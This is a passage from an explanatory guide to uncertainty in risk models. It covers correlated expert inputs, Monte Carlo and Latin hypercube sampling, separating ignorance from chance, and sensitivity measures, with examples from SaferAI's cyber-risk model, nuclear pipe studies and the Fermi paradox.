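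An analyst can check whether experts who give high numbers for one step also give high numbers for the next. But with nine experts, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to differ clearly from chance. It is easier to run the model with and without this correlation and report both results. The same choice arises in the 2022 survey-based estimate of the risk of losing control of AI.

### Links between inputs

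Whole-expert draws link inputs only through differences between experts, but a single expert's errors may also be linked. For example, someone who underestimates what AI systems will be able to do may give figures that are too low for attempts and for both barriers.

If the modeller knows the shared cause, the cleanest solution is to add it to the model as a common parent node, a quantity that affects several others. Suppose nobody knows whether future attackers will be skilled, and both possibilities are equally likely. Skilled attackers pass the two barriers of the example model with chances of 0.2 and 0.03, and unskilled ones with chances of 0.05 and 0.0033. Each draw selects a skill level and uses the matching pair of chances. The mean chance of passing both barriers is then about 0.0031, compared with about 0.0021 if each draw selected the two chances independently.

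When the cause is unclear, the analyst can impose a rank correlation with a method that Ronald Iman and W. J. Conover published in 1982. The computer draws a column of values for each input, then reorders the columns until their ranks have the desired correlation. No value changes, so every input keeps its distribution. In the first section's example model, the three listed draws have a mean rate of about 0.014. Reordering the same nine numbers so that the highest values fall in the same draw raises the highest rate to 60 × 0.13 × 0.02 = 0.156 and the mean to about 0.053.

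A copula does the same job with a formula. It is a function C that joins the separate distributions F₁ and F₂ into a joint one:

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

With the most familiar kind of copula, the computer draws correlated values from bell curves, converts each to a percentile, and sets each input to the value at that percentile of its own distribution. The choice of copula matters because two copulas with the same rank correlation can differ in how often extreme values occur together, and experts rarely have a view on that.

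For the example model, the pocket-calculator method from the first section still works. If the logarithms of each pair of inputs have a correlation ρ, the squared σ of the product is

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2ρ(σ₁σ₂ + σ₁σ₃ + σ₂σ₃)

| Correlation ρ | Median rate | Mean rate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.036 | 0.0007 to 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0003 to 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.00017 to 0.6 |

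With full positive dependence, the mean is about six times as high as with independent inputs. All three inputs are then always at the same percentile, so multiplying their low ends together and their high ends together gives the correct 90% range. The median is the same in both cases, so an analyst who reports only the median wouldn't notice the dependence.

### What SaferAI chose

For each sample, Murray and colleagues pick one expert at random, with equal probability, and use all of that expert's estimates. They keep each expert's estimates together because those estimates are correlated, and drawing them separately would lose the correlation. This suits their questions because the experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one succeeded.

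Weighting experts equally saves researchers the work of finding test questions, but it makes the result depend on who joined the panel. Each view counts in proportion to the number of panelists who hold it. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. If two more pessimists had accepted, the mean would have risen without any new evidence about attackers.

Murray and colleagues left out copulas "for simplicity", but they are less clear about whether they used common parents. In one passage of the methodology, they describe common parents alongside copulas and say the cyber example did not use such advanced methods. In another, they say common parents handle shared causes such as an attacker's skill. The cyber models have one visible common parent, the AI system's benchmark score, which affects many steps. But the main results hold that score fixed, either at the level of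 the best current system or at the maximum. A fixed score can't make the inputs rise and fall together from one draw to the next, so any remaining dependence between them must come from switching experts.

Omitting the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success could make the mean too low or too high. In the example model, if weak barriers attract attackers, so that the logarithm of the number of attempts has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of the chance of passing each barrier, the mean rate rises from 0.036 to about 0.078. If defenders instead strengthen the barriers in response to frequent attacks, and the correlation is −0.5, the mean falls to about 0.017.

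Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. When an attacker can try several routes, Murray and colleagues assume that the routes succeed or fail independently, so two routes with a 50% chance each give a 75% chance that at least one works. If the same security team guards both routes, and the routes tend to succeed or fail together, the true figure is closer to 50%.

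## How does the sampling run, and how are ignorance and chance kept apart?

Sampling can begin once every input has a distribution and the analyst has chosen a rule for pooling the experts' estimates. A single loop of draws from these distributions shows how uncertain the yearly catastrophe rate is. What happens over the next ten years also depends on chance, so simulating it takes a second loop inside the first. Analysts disagree about when the second loop is worth having and how to read the ranges it produces.

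### One loop

For the example model with independent inputs, the procedure is:

1. Pick a random number between 0 and 1 for each input, and take the value at that percentile of the input's distribution. For attempts, 0.5 gives 10 a year and 0.95 gives 100.
2. Multiply the three values to get a yearly catastrophe rate.
3. Store the rate together with the inputs that produced it.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are 10,000 stored rates.
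5. Average the rates to get the mean, and sort them to get the median and the 90% range.

With a panel of experts, each draw starts by choosing one expert. Inputs that depend on others are sampled after them, so attackers' skill is sampled before a barrier that depends on it. Murray and colleagues work through their networks in this order.

### The error that sampling adds

Someone who repeats the procedure with new random numbers will get a slightly different mean. The standard error measures how much the mean typically varies between runs:

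standard error = standard deviation of the results ÷ √(number of draws)

The standard deviation of a lognormal is its mean times √(e^(σ²) − 1). In the example model σ² is 2.58, so the standard deviation is about 3.5 times the mean, or 0.127. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is 0.127/√10,000, or about 0.0013, which is 3.5% of the mean. About 95% of runs of this size would estimate the mean at between 0.034 and 0.039.

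Halving this error takes four times as many draws, and a million draws would reduce it to 0.35%. The 90% range would still run from 0.0007 to 0.14, because it comes from what the experts don't know. An analyst who reported a rate of "0.0364, give or take 0.0001" from a million draws would be stating the sampling error correctly, but a reader could easily think the rate of catastrophes was known that precisely.

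The mean's standard error is as large as 3.5% because a few high draws have so much influence on it. The highest 500 of the 10,000 rates account for nearly half of the mean, and the highest ten account for about 7%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest draws are, so its standard error is only about 2%.

Estimating the probability of rare outcomes takes more draws for a similar reason. If an outcome has probability p, then N draws produce it about p × N times, and the relative error of the estimate is roughly 1 ÷ √(p × N). An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand turns up about ten times in 10,000 draws, so the relative error is about 32%. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100,000 draws. An outcome with a probability of one in a million will probably not turn up at all in 10,000 draws, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that it can't happen.

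Very wide inputs cause the same trouble. Widening the range for attempts to match Haran's figure for overconfidence gave a mean of about 3,400 a year. Half of that mean comes from values so high that only about three draws in 10,000 reach them. The standard error after 10,000 draws is more than three times the mean. Most runs would underestimate the mean, and a few would greatly overestimate it. The analyst might not notice, because the usual estimate of the error comes from the same draws and would probably be too low as well. Using a formula for the mean is safer when one exists, as it does here.

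### Latin hypercube sampling

A short run of random draws can easily miss part of an input's distribution. Ten draws, for example, have about a 35% chance of including none from the highest tenth. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this by dividing each input's distribution into as many equally probable slices as there are draws and taking one value from each slice. The computer then shuffles each input's values separately and combines them so that each draw has one value for every input.

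Here is a run of five draws from the example model. For simplicity, the run uses the middle of each slice, though the computer would normally pick a random point in it.

| Attempts per year | First barrier | Second barrier | Resulting yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.172 | 0.0070 | 0.0120 |
| 60 | 0.080 | 0.0100 | 0.0480 |
| 1.7 | 0.125 | 0.0235 | 0.0050 |
| 21 | 0.058 | 0.0142 | 0.0173 |
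| 4.8 | 0.100 | 0.0042 | 0.0020 |

Each column contains one value from each fifth of its distribution. To correlate the inputs, an analyst can replace the random shuffle with the Iman and Conover reordering.

With 10,000 draws of the example model, Latin hypercube sampling reduces the standard error of the mean from 3.5% to about 2.3%. Ordinary sampling would need about 23,000 draws to do as well. The gain is limited because the method evens out the draws for each input separately, but not their combinations. Chance still determines whether the highest number of attempts is paired with a weak barrier or a strong one. If the model added its inputs instead of multiplying them, nearly all of the sampling error in the mean would disappear. The method helps much less with outcomes that require several extreme inputs at once.

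### Two loops

A yearly rate of 0.01 doesn't determine how many catastrophes the next decade will bring. To simulate that as well, the computer runs one loop inside another:

1. In the outer loop, draw one value for every unknown parameter and calculate the yearly rate.
2. Hold that rate fixed and simulate ten years, counting the catastrophes that happen by chance.
3. Repeat step 2 for 1,000 simulated decades. This is the inner loop.
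4. Record the share of those decades with at least one catastrophe, the share with at least two, and so on.
5. Go back to step 1 and repeat until there are 1,000 sets of shares.

The total is 1,000 × 1,000, or a million simulated decades. If the model took one second per run, a single loop of 1,000 draws would take 17 minutes, and the two loops would take more than 11 days.

Running too few simulations in the inner loop makes the experts look more uncertain than they are, because sampling noise adds to the differences between outer draws. At a rate of 0.01, about 95 of the 1,000 simulated decades contain a catastrophe, give or take nine. With ten simulated decades per outer draw, the recorded share could only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on.

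The example model doesn't actually need an inner loop. If catastrophes strike independently at a constant rate, then

chance of at least one in ten years = 1 − e^(−10 × rate)

so 1,000 calculations replace a million simulations. Similar formulas give the chance of two or more. Each outer draw produces one curve, which shows how likely each level of harm is, and all the draws together produce the family of risk curves that Kaplan and Garrick wanted. Touzet and colleagues describe a ladder that Paté-Cornell published in 1996, in which Level 1 identifies only the worst case and Level 5, the most sophisticated, presents a family of curves like this. The table shows three curves from the example model and the average over all the draws.

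| Yearly rate | At least one catastrophe in ten years | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 (5th percentile) | 0.7% | 0.002% | almost 0 |
| 0.01 (median) | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.14 (95th percentile) | 75% | 41% | 17% |
| Average over all draws | 19% | 6.6% | 3.2% |

The chance of three or more catastrophes, averaged over all draws, is about 200 times the chance at the median rate. Nearly all of that average comes from draws with high rates, so an analyst who looked only at the median curve would miss it.

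Food safety analysts use the same procedure but call chance "variability" and ignorance "uncertainty". *The mc2d package*, a statistical software manual by Pouillot, Delignette-Muller and colleagues, illustrates it with invented data on toddlers who eat ground beef contaminated with *E. coli*. Some children face a higher risk than others because portions differ in size and some families cook the meat rare. A single loop over those differences gives an average risk of illness of about 5%, and 2.5% of the children face a risk above 20.3%. That loop assumes the analyst knows exactly how contaminated the meat is and how likely each bacterium is to cause illness. When an outer loop varies these two numbers, the best estimate of the average risk is 4.6%, with a 95% range from 2.4% to 7.9%.

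The term "one loop" is ambiguous, because the loop in the beef example covers only the variation among children, while SaferAI's loop covers only the experts' ignorance.

### What each figure answers

Running the example model with two loops gives three correct but different measures of the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years: 9.5% at the median rate, a 90% range from 0.7% to 75%, and an average of 19%.

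The 9.5% is the chance if the true rate is 0.01. It is also the middle of the distribution, so the experts' answers imply that the true chance is equally likely to be above or below it. Someone who has to decide whether to bet on a catastrophe within ten years needs the 19%, which takes account of every rate that the experts consider possible. (Which average makes the better headline figure is a separate question, and it matters a great deal for estimates of losing control of AI.)

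The range from 0.7% to 75% shows how far the estimate could move if someone learned the true rate. A regulator might require 95% confidence that the ten-year chance is below 10%. The chance is above 10% in about 49% of the draws, so the example model fails that test badly, although the 9.5% estimate alone would seem to pass.

An analyst can also get the answer wrong by putting the mean rate, 0.036, into the formula, which gives 30% instead of 19%. The expected number of catastrophes in ten years is 0.36, but many of them fall in the same decades in the draws with high rates, so fewer decades contain any.

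A single loop is enough to get the 19%. It draws a rate, simulates one decade at that rate, and repeats. After enough draws, 19% of the decades will contain a catastrophe. But this method mixes ignorance with chance, so the range from 0.7% to 75% can't be recovered from the pooled results.

### Why SaferAI uses one loop

Murray and colleagues didn't simulate chance outcomes because they wanted to keep the process transparent and reproducible. They list a second loop among possible extensions, which they say they left out to keep a first attempt simple and easy to interpret, "not because they are inapplicable".

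Murray and colleagues' questions fit this choice because they ask for an average and a range showing how uncertain that average is. The spread in their cyberattack results therefore represents uncertainty about the mean annual damage.

Even one sampling loop does more to quantify uncertainty than most work on AI catastrophes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that such work usually conveys uncertainty through narrative or alternative scenarios, without explicit probabilities, although researchers disagree about both how the scenarios would unfold and the key numbers.

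However, a single loop over ignorance can't support every claim SaferAI wants to make. Murray and colleagues give two examples of conclusions their method should allow: 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, and a stated probability that annual cyber damages will exceed some amount. One loop is enough for the first, but the second also depends on chance.

Suppose each catastrophe in the example model costs $1 billion. At the median rate, the expected damage is $10 million a year, with a 90% range of $0.7 million to $140 million. The actual damage will be zero in almost every year and $1 billion or more in the others. Only 0.75% of draws put the expected damage above $500 million, but the chance that next year's actual damage exceeds $500 million is about 3.1%. Mistaking the first figure for the second would understate the chance of a very bad year by a factor of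 four.

This matters less when attacks are frequent and similar in size. If about 1,000 independent attacks succeed each year, the number typically varies by about 3% from year to year, and the actual damage will be close to the expected damage. A single loop therefore suits ordinary ransomware better than rare attacks on infrastructure.

Damage can vary widely from year to year even when attacks are frequent. In the earlier case, 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and the hundredth costs $90 million. Suppose that 100 attacks succeed every year, and each has a one in a hundred chance of being a $90 million attack. The expected damage is about $100 million a year, but 37% of years would have no large attack and only $10 million in damage, while 26% would have at least two large attacks and about $190 million or more in damage.

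Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates total risk in such cases. That depends on how experts arrive at their averages. If an expert correctly includes the $90 million attack in the average, the expected damage is right, and the method leaves out only the chance of a very bad year. If the expert thinks of a typical attack, the expected damage is too low as well. A second loop alone would not fix that, because experts would first have to say how damage varies between attacks.

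### When the outer range is not a confidence range

Two loops can also mislead. Jyrkama and Pandey (2015), engineers at the University of Waterloo in Canada, explain how in *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties*. They consider a pipe in a nuclear plant that leaks once a crack has grown through its wall:

time to leak = time until a crack starts + wall thickness ÷ crack growth rate

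The pipe wall is 40 millimetres thick. A crack usually takes decades to start, but then grows by an average of 5 millimetres a month and gets through the wall in about eight months. Jyrkama and Pandey assume that the distributions for the starting time and the growth rate are exactly right. Even so, nobody can predict when a particular pipe will leak, and the 95% range for that time is 150 to 750 months. But the probability of a leak within 60 years is a fixed number, 96%, and the only uncertainty about it is sampling error.

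Suppose an analyst labels the starting time as ignorance and puts it in the outer loop. Each outer draw fixes a starting time, so the chance of a leak by a given month is nearly always close to 0% or 100%. With the engineers' distributions, the 90% range for the chance of a leak within 400 months is 0% to 100%. If the analyst puts the growth rate in the outer loop instead, the range is about 41% to 42.5%. The average is about 42% in both cases.

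Jyrkama and Pandey call these ranges sensitivity bounds because they show how strongly the result depends on whatever is in the outer loop. They help show which variable matters most. But someone who mistook them for confidence bounds would think the chance of a leak within 400 months was completely unknown, when by assumption it is known exactly.

Jyrkama and Pandey accept the use of two loops when the parameters of a distribution are themselves uncertain, for instance because engineers estimated them from a few old pipes. The probability of a leak is then uncertain too, and the outer loop shows how uncertain it is. University of Waterloo's *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments*, a short summary of the argument, attributes the confusion to arbitrary labels. Some programs, including one for modelling fractures in reactor pipes, let users decide whether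 each variable counts as chance or ignorance.

### A test with two kinds of attacker

To test the objection on attackers' skill, suppose attackers make exactly 10 attempts a year. Per attempt, a skilled attacker has a 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 chance of getting past both barriers, and an unskilled one has a 0.05 × 0.0033 = 0.000165 chance. The outer loop picks either skill level with equal probability. Over ten years, or 100 attempts, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 45% if the attackers are skilled and 1.6% if they are unskilled, and the average is 23%.

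If all future attackers will have the same skill level and nobody knows which, the range from 1.6% to 45% reflects genuine uncertainty. Better intelligence about the attackers would move the estimate to one end or the other. If instead we know that half of all attempts come from skilled attackers and half from unskilled ones, in random order, each attempt has an average chance of about 0.0031. The ten-year chance is then 27%, with no range around it because the mix is known. A program that samples skill in its outer loop would still report 1.6% to 45%.

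So Jyrkama and Pandey are right about the range. They also point out that the average stays the same whichever variable goes in the outer loop, but that is because each run in their example follows one pipe and uses each variable once. With 100 attempts, the average is 23% if skill is treated as ignorance and drawn once for all the attempts, and 27% if it is treated as chance and drawn again for each attempt. The average is lower when all attackers share one skill level because catastrophes bunch together in the decades with skilled attackers, so fewer decades have any.

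The objection mostly doesn't apply to SaferAI's distributions. An expert's range for the average chance of success describes an uncertain parameter, and Jyrkama and Pandey accept an outer loop in that case. But if the expert instead gave the range between well-defended and badly defended companies, the outer loop would be sampling variation among targets, and the result would be a sensitivity bound.

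### Does the label change the conclusion?

Engineers often can't tell whether to classify an uncertainty as ignorance or chance. Some say this doesn't matter as long as the conclusions don't depend on the choice. In *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications*, Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson (2012) of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory checked whether the conclusions depend on it.

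One model calculates the pressure that would rupture a weld in a reactor's pipework after 60 years of corrosion. Seven versions of it had the same input distributions but labelled the main inputs differently. One version labelled them all as chance, another labelled them all as ignorance, and five used a mix of the two. An eighth version made the parameters of two distributions uncertain. Each version ran 3,000 inner draws for every one of 3,000 outer draws, or nine million calculations.

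When Unwin and colleagues pooled all the results, the labels made almost no difference, as expected, because pooling doesn't use them. The share of runs in which a crack started within 60 years ranged from 96.17% to 96.26% across the seven versions.

The results changed when Unwin and colleagues kept ignorance and chance apart. For each outer draw, they averaged the rupture pressure over the inner draws. They then found the pressure that this average had a 95% chance of exceeding, which would be a cautious basis for a decision. That pressure varied by more than 30 megapascals between versions, about twice the pipe's operating pressure of 15.5 megapascals. Much of the difference came from the label on one input, the stress that welding leaves in the metal. To get a more stable figure, they also tried combining low percentiles from the inner and outer loops. The combination of the two 25th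 percentiles varied less, but still too much for them to call it robust. They concluded that analysts who want to keep the distinction need better grounds for assigning the labels.

This was one simplified weld model, and where Unwin and colleagues had little published information on an input's uncertainty, they generally assumed a range of 10% either side of a standard value. But the example model gives a similar result. Its widest input is the number of attempts, which so far has been a fixed number that nobody knows. Suppose instead that it varies by chance from year to year, with the same distribution, and only the barriers are unknown:

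| How the model treats attempts | Median ten-year chance | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown number for all ten years | 9.5% | 0.7% to 75% |
| A new chance value every year | 22% | 7% to 56% |

The median has more than doubled and the range has narrowed, although no expert has changed an answer. The median rises because over ten years at least one year is likely to have an unusually large number of attempts. A reader of an AI risk estimate therefore needs to know each input's distribution and whether the modeller drew the input once or every year.

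### A fact about the world or a modelling choice?

If ignorance means any uncertainty that research could reduce, the line between ignorance and chance is largely a choice. Unwin and colleagues note that, outside quantum physics, people call an uncertainty irreducible more for practical reasons than on principle. For example, a national model of ransomware would treat whether a particular company's backups work as chance, although the company's own staff could find out in an afternoon. Unwin and colleagues also mention the argument that a decision-maker faces the same practical problem whether an uncertainty comes from the system or from limited knowledge.

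Whether all the attempts share one value or each has its own is a fact about the world, even if it is hard to establish, and it affects what can be learned from experience. In the example model, the chance of a catastrophe in the first ten years is 19%. If the rate is fixed but unknown, ten years without a catastrophe make the high rates less plausible, and the chance for the following ten years falls to about 12.5%. If each year's rate were instead a new draw from a known distribution, unrelated to the last, ten years without a catastrophe would not change the estimate for the next ten.

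It is therefore better for a modeller to ask whether the same value would apply every time than whether research could reduce the uncertainty. For many inputs the answer is partly yes. For example, the number of attempts probably varies from year to year around an average that nobody knows. The average then belongs in the outer loop and the yearly variation in the inner loop, as in the eighth version of the weld model. The drawback is that the expert has to answer two sets of questions, one about the average and one about the variation.

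There is no clear way to separate ignorance from chance for an event that can happen only once, as may be true of losing control of AI, because no series of cases would show which uncertainties are shared and which vary. Some analysts would object to describing such deep ignorance with a single distribution, and would use bounds such as probability boxes instead. If a single distribution is acceptable, the probability of the event is the average over all the draws, and the range around it shows how far that probability could move if someone learned the true values of the inputs.

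## Which inputs dominate the result, and how can one tell?

Learning an input's true value narrows the range around a risk estimate, much more for some inputs than for others. In a model that multiplies its inputs, the one with the widest range usually contributes most of the uncertainty. Analysts have several tools for measuring each input's contribution in models too complicated to work out by hand, and another for checking whether the uncertainty matters to a decision. Sometimes a single input accounts for almost all of the uncertainty, as in a well-known 2018 calculation of how likely it is that humanity is alone in the universe.

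### Why the widest input wins

In the example model, the variance of the logarithm of the rate is the sum of the inputs' squared σ values, about 2.58. Attempts contribute 1.96 of that, or 76%. The 90% range now extends a factor of 14 either side of the median, and the last column of the table shows how much it would shrink if one input were known exactly.

| Input | Experts know it to within a factor of | Share of the variance of the log rate | Factor either side of the median after learning it |
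|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 76% | 3.7 |
| Second barrier | 3 | 17% | 11 |
| First barrier | 2 | 7% | 13 |

A study that removed all uncertainty about the first barrier would leave the estimate almost as uncertain as before. On a logarithmic scale, the range for attempts is 3.3 times as wide as the range for the first barrier. Variance grows with the square of the width, so attempts contribute 11 times as much variance. If the modeller added a fourth input that experts knew only to within a factor of 1,000, that input would account for 87% of the variance, and the share from attempts would fall to 10%.

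An input's share of the variance depends on how uncertain the experts are about it, so a large share doesn't mean that the input has a large effect on the risk. Halving the number of attempts halves the rate, and so does halving the chance of passing either barrier. The shares change as knowledge improves. If the number of attempts were known exactly, the second barrier would account for 72% of the remaining variance.

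### Tools for more complicated models

The simplest method is to move one input at a time from its 5th to its 95th percentile, holding the others at their medians, and record how much the result changes. This takes only two extra runs per input, but it can miss inputs that matter in combination. Suppose a cellar floods only if both the main pump and the spare fail. If the analyst assumes that one pump works while varying the other, neither pump will seem to matter.

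The Morris method reduces this problem by changing one input at a time from many random starting points. An input whose effect differs greatly between starting points interacts with other inputs or has a curved effect. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, tried the method on a model of metal strength with ten inputs. With 44 runs, it identified the same three leading inputs as an analysis that used two million runs.

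If the analyst has already stored 10,000 draws, the rank correlation between each input and the result can be calculated without running the model again. However, this only works if the result consistently rises or falls as the input increases. If a drug is dangerous at both low and high doses, the rank correlation between dose and danger can be zero, even though the dose determines the danger.

Sobol indices, which the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol introduced, don't have this weakness. A sensitivity index is a number that says how much of the output's uncertainty is due to one input. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order Sobol index is

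S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X] is the average result when X has a particular value and the other inputs vary. An analyst can estimate it by sorting the stored draws by X, splitting them into, say, 50 groups, and averaging the results in each group. If the 50 averages differ widely, X matters a lot. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of all the results. It equals the share of the variance that learning X would remove on average.

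A first-order index can still miss interactions. Toss two coins and ask whether they match. Looking at one coin doesn't help, so both first-order indices are zero. The total Sobol index catches this, because it measures the share of the variance that would remain if every other input were known:

T = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] ÷ Var(Y)

Each coin has a total index of 100%. Total indices can add up to more than 100% because they count every interaction once for each input involved. Shapley values, which come from game theory, instead split each interaction among the inputs that cause it, so the shares add up to 100%.

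Both Sobol indices rely on variance. In *A new uncertainty importance measure* (2007), Borgonovo argues that variance is not enough to describe what a decision-maker knows, except in special cases such as a result that follows a bell curve. His alternative, delta, compares whole distributions:

δ = ½ × E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | X)| dy]

The analyst plots the probability density of the results twice, once with all inputs varying and once with one input, X, held fixed. Averaging half the area between the two curves over the possible values of X gives a number from 0 to 1, where 0 means that X has no bearing on the result.

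For the example model, the tools give these results:

| Tool | Attempts | Second barrier | First barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate when only this input varies | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.0033 to 0.03 | 0.005 to 0.02 |
| Rank correlation | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| First-order Sobol index, log rate | 76% | 17% | 7% |
| First-order Sobol index, rate | 50% | 5% | 2% |
| Total Sobol index, rate | 93% | 39% | 18% |
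| Shapley value, rate | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| Delta | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The inputs rank in the same order throughout, but the first-order share for attempts falls from 76% to 50% if the analyst doesn't take logarithms. On the logarithmic scale, the inputs' effects add. On the ordinary scale, 44% of the variance comes from interactions, because a high number of attempts does most damage when the barriers are also weak. The logarithmic scale is better for judging how many powers of ten the estimate could be off by, and the ordinary scale is better for studying expected damage. Delta is the same on both scales.

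In Francom and Nachtsheim's metal model, one input supplied about 70% of the variance, another 10% and a third 5%. Delta, however, put the three much closer together and swapped the second and third. In *Measuring Uncertainty Importance*, Borgonovo (2006) similarly found that different methods identified the same unimportant inputs but ranked the important ones differently. An analyst can therefore be fairly confident about which inputs to stop studying, but less confident about which of two leading inputs to study first.

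Delta also has drawbacks. It gives a change among harmless outcomes the same weight as a change among disastrous ones, and its values don't add up to a meaningful total. *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021) describes the second problem.

Correlated inputs complicate all of these tools. An input with no effect of its own can have a high rank correlation or delta because it is correlated with one that does. First-order Sobol indices also no longer cleanly separate the inputs' contributions to the variance. In *Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Model Calibration, Validation, and Risk Analysis*, Safta, Sargsyan and colleagues used total indices for a part of their aeronautical model that had correlated inputs, mainly to find inputs they could safely fix at standard values.

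Whole-expert draws, which SaferAI uses, create this kind of correlation. One remedy is to treat the choice of expert as an input with its own index. A high index would mean that the uncertainty comes mainly from disagreement between experts, and a low index would mean that it comes mainly from the width of each expert's ranges.

### When the dominant input doesn't matter

Suppose each catastrophe in the example model costs $1 billion, so the expected damage is about $36.4 million a year. A regulator can afford only one of two programmes. Programme A halves the chance of passing the first barrier. Programme B reduces the chance of passing the second barrier by either 20% or 90%, which the regulator considers equally likely. A leaves 50% of the damage and B leaves 45% on average, so the regulator chooses B.

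Attempts supply 76% of the variance, but counting them exactly wouldn't help the regulator choose between A and B, because their number multiplies the damage under both programmes. Finding out how well B works would be much more useful. If B prevents 90% of the damage, the regulator keeps it and 10% remains. If B prevents 20%, the regulator switches to A and 50% remains. The average remaining damage falls from 45% to 30%, which saves about $5.5 million a year. B's effectiveness has no sensitivity index in the original risk model because that model describes the world without either programme.

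The expected value of information measures this directly. For an input X and a choice between decisions d, it is

value of learning X = min E[cost of d] − E[min E[cost of d | X]]

where each minimum is over the available decisions. The first term is the expected cost of the best decision today. The second is the average cost if the regulator learns X first and then chooses.

Knowing an input can be worthless for one decision and valuable for another. Suppose the regulator is deciding whether to buy programme A for $10 million a year. The programme prevents about $18.2 million of damage on average, so the regulator would buy it. But there is a 61% chance that attempts are below about 15 a year, in which case the programme would cost more than it saved. For this decision, knowing the number of attempts is worth about $3.7 million a year, compared with $0.9 million for the second barrier and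 $0.2 million for the first.

These figures are upper limits, because research rarely determines an input exactly. Calculating them also requires a list of possible decisions and a price for the harm, and people may never agree on a price for a catastrophe that kills millions. Engineers sometimes use the term more loosely. *From inference to design* (Gray, Wimbush and colleagues, 2021) applies it to an analysis of how each unknown parameter affects the bounds on a system's output. Such an analysis helps decide what to study first, but it doesn't show whether the study is worth its cost.

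### How many civilisations are there?

The physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked why, in such a vast universe, we see no sign of anyone else. The puzzle seems sharpest to people who use the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of detectable civilisations in our galaxy:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of those stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. f_l is the fraction of habitable planets where life begins, f_i is the fraction of those where intelligence evolves, and f_c is the fraction of those where a civilisation sends out detectable signals. L is how many years the signals last. With optimistic best guesses, N can easily be in the thousands or millions.

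In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, then at the University of Oxford, argued that the paradox comes from multiplying single estimates of uncertain factors. Their example uses nine made-up factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Multiplying the nine averages of 0.1 gives each star a one in a billion chance of a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average and practically no chance of being empty. But when the nine factors are sampled repeatedly, the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because some draws include several low values, which make the product much smaller.

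They then did the same with published estimates for each factor, having a computer pick one value per factor at random, multiply the values and repeat. This treated disagreement between researchers as a rough measure of ignorance, even though most had published single numbers. It also mixed values from different authors, like the separate draws described earlier. The results ranged over many powers of ten and gave a real chance that the galaxy is empty.

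A collection of published values is a poor substitute for a panel of experts. Sandberg and his co-authors suspected that the published values were skewed high, since people who doubt that aliens exist seldom publish estimates. A critic also traced six of the lowest values to their sources and found that four were misreported. One was the chance that a particular kind of long molecule would form at random, which its author had not offered as an estimate of how often life begins.

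### The origin of life takes over

For their main result, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord therefore asked what science can rule out. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, list the ranges they used:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| Fraction with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
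| Fraction of living planets with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of those with detectable signals | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years that signals last | 100 to 10 billion |

Within each range, every power of ten is equally likely. The origin of life needed a different approach, because nobody knows how it happened. They modelled it as a chance event that occurs at a rate λ per unit of volume and time:

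f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt)

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" writes the expected number of times that life begins on a habitable planet as λVt, where λ is the rate at which life begins per unit of volume and time, V is the volume where the chemistry can happen, and t is the time available. The paper gives λVt a lognormal distribution with a median near 1 and a standard deviation of 50 on a logarithmic scale.

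Such a wide range is more reasonable than it looks. Suppose life requires one particular sequence of RNA, a chain molecule built from four kinds of unit. Each extra unit makes the sequence four times less likely to form by chance, so if the required length is uncertain by 50 units, the rate is uncertain by a factor of about 10^30. But many sequences may work, or chemistry may favour the ones that do, and then life could begin almost anywhere.

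The mean of the distribution was 27 million civilisations in the galaxy, but the median was 0.32. In 52% of draws the galaxy had fewer than one expected civilisation, and in 38% the whole observable universe did. The fact that nobody has detected any aliens raised these probabilities to 53–99.6% for the galaxy and 39–85% for the universe, depending on how easily we would have noticed them.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from one factor. With the distributions as Baak and Snoek list them, the origin of life supplies about 96% of the variance of log N, and the lifetime of signals most of the rest. Sandberg and his co-authors also set every other factor to its most optimistic value and let only the origin of life vary. The chance of fewer than one civilisation was still 41% for the galaxy and 32% for the universe. (What a modeller can do about an input that is this poorly constrained is a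 separate problem.)

In about half of the draws, life begins on more than 99% of habitable planets, and in another 46% of draws it begins on fewer than 1%. Only about one draw in twenty falls in between. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) defends expecting such extremes with a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Someone who tries to dissolve an unknown chemical in many samples of water should expect it to dissolve nearly every time or almost never, because a result near 50% would require finely balanced conditions. The analogy is imperfect because the chemist would exist whether or not the chemical dissolved, but we would not exist if life had failed to begin on Earth.

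### Objections to the result

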